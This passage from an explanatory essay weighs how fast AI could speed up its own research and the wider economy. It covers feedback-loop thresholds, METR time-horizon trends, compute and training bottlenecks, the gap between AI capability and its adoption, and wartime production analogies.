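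Demirer and colleagues found that extra code doesn't produce an equal amount of finished work, so the 26% is a better guide to the pace of research than the 90%. If research tasks were needed in fixed proportions, handing 26% of them to AI would raise research output by at most 35%. The true effect could be larger, since AI also helps with work that people lead. But the 26% is Anthropic's estimate and relies partly on ratings by its own models.

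Independent tests suggest that the share will keep rising. In November 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* that AI's "time horizon" was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

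If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a month of working time (about 167 hours) in under ten months. A system with that horizon would still fail half of month-long tasks. METR's tasks are also mostly software problems, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. In Epoch AI's trial, models did worse at judging which research findings mattered.

### When would AI research accelerate by itself?

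Cunningham and colleagues propose a test for whether the software feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether progress would speed up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same.

The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI's abilities by combining results from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that software has to become about 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point. They also suggest that efficiency grows steadily only if research effort grows about as fast. Each extra point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive, or the next point will take longer to reach.

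Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. In Yudkowsky's analogy of a nuclear pile, each improvement supplies about 60% of what is needed to keep the reaction going. Progress continues because companies keep adding researchers and chips. The 9% is an average over the period since coding agents appeared, and there is good evidence that the figure has been rising.

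The threshold is uncertain too. The 15% figure is based on the assumption that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually produces an equal percentage increase in efficiency. Chan and colleagues cite estimates from three areas of AI research in which efficiency rises 1.2 to 1.9 times as much as effort. The threshold would be about 13% at a ratio of 1.2 and about 8% at 1.9, and AI would already have passed 8%. Chan and colleagues still think AI hasn't reached the threshold, although newer systems are probably getting close.

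They calculate that if AI did all AI research, these higher returns would make progress ten times as fast as today's within about a year and a half. The calculation assumes that the returns stay this high and that nothing else slows progress.

### Experiments, computing power and customers

One of many possible obstacles to a fast takeoff is the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went into the final training of its products, and most of the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

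How serious this is depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large systems. Chan and colleagues report that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest there would be no software-driven explosion. But researchers can already predict some results in large systems from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do so.

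Training also takes time. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the "generation time". If a new system takes three months of research and three months of training, cutting the research time to zero would only halve the generation time.

Economists often describe self-improvement with the equation

dA/dt = kAʳ

where A is the AI's ability. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on the form of the equation. If growth equals A × log A instead, ability eventually outpaces every exponential curve but never becomes infinite. Reaching infinity in finite time would require the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord does not expect any real system to get that far, but the point has a practical side: growth can keep accelerating very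 rapidly only while companies can keep shortening the loop or making each improvement larger.

AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power. If AI eliminated the computing power needed for one step, training would become twice as efficient, but further gains would require improving the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce "growth spurts", which could look like the start of an explosion and then fade.

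Ordinary customers matter because their payments help cover the cost of computing power. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has typically grown about threefold a year, but that outside investors still provide most of the money the companies spend. Slow adoption will therefore have little effect on AI research as long as investors expect adoption to speed up. If they lose patience, research could slow quickly, even at a company whose software was improving as fast as ever.

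### Does unused capability make later change more abrupt?

If AI improves faster than firms use it, more and more of its ability goes unused. Some people conclude that slow diffusion only postpones the shock and makes it larger.

In the earlier example, the growing amount of unused AI ability causes a sudden jump in output if the lag shrinks quickly, but not if it stays constant. With a constant three-year lag, AI adds 8% to output in year 6 and 16% in year 7, so total output grows by about 7%. If the lag instead shrinks from three years to one during that year, firms catch up on three years of progress in a single year. AI's contribution then rises from 8% to 64%, and total output grows by 52%.

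So the argument depends on what could shorten the lag for many firms at once. A change in the law might do this, as might an AI that can install and supervise itself. Obstacles that differ from firm to firm, such as disorganized records or a suspicious workforce, would probably disappear one firm at a time.

A sudden rise in AI use would also require more computers. If customers had been buying little AI, suppliers would have had less reason to build data centers. Much of AI's unused ability could then not be put to use, because there would be too few chips to run a capable model everywhere it could do the work. More efficient software would ease this shortage but might not remove it.

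Factory electrification is the best-known case of delayed gains arriving together. Growth in output per hour in American manufacturing rose sharply in the 1920s, but only to about 5.6% a year, and electricity caused at most half of that growth. This is far slower than an economy doubling in a year. But electrification may be a poor guide to AI, because factory owners had to rebuild with human labor and electric motors could not help them plan the work.

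The dangers of AI may arrive before the economic gains. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits, because nearly all of them must be automated first, but may bring the risks forward, because breaking a single link can do great harm. For example, a person who used AI to hack the financial system would need only one capable model.

### How far urgency can shorten the delay

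Wartime production is the usual example of how fast an economy can change when a government thinks its survival is at stake. American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, equivalent to doubling output every year. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and completed the first bomber there in the autumn of 1942, but the plant did not reach a rate of one an hour until 1944. Even with nearly unlimited money and orders, an experienced manufacturer took about three years to get a new factory to full production.

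Davidson guessed that spending on AI chips would double about every three years, based on the wartime growth of munitions, recent semiconductor sales and the time needed to build a chip factory.

Growth has since been much faster, without a war. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Some of this growth comes from better chips, and some probably comes from converting existing capacity, as car factories did in 1942 when they stopped making cars. Chipmakers can make AI chips with capacity they would otherwise have used for phones and other products. Growth of this kind is quick until there is no more capacity to convert. After that it depends on new factories, and the three years at Willow Run may be a better guide to its pace.

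Conversion also takes resources from other uses. During the war, for example, some American farmers could not get tractors. A crash program to build data centers could similarly delay other projects that need electricians, transformers or chips, including building the robots that would let AI do physical work.

The war is a weaker guide to how fast AI could spread among ordinary users. The government ordered the bombers, paid for them and trained people to fly them, so Ford didn't have to persuade thousands of separate customers to reorganize their businesses. A government could do much the same for AI in its own armed forces, laboratories and offices, and it could pay for chip factories and power stations. It would have more trouble getting millions of private firms to use AI well. A firm ordered to install AI could meet its target without changing anything else, as most American firms that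 adopted AI voluntarily have done.
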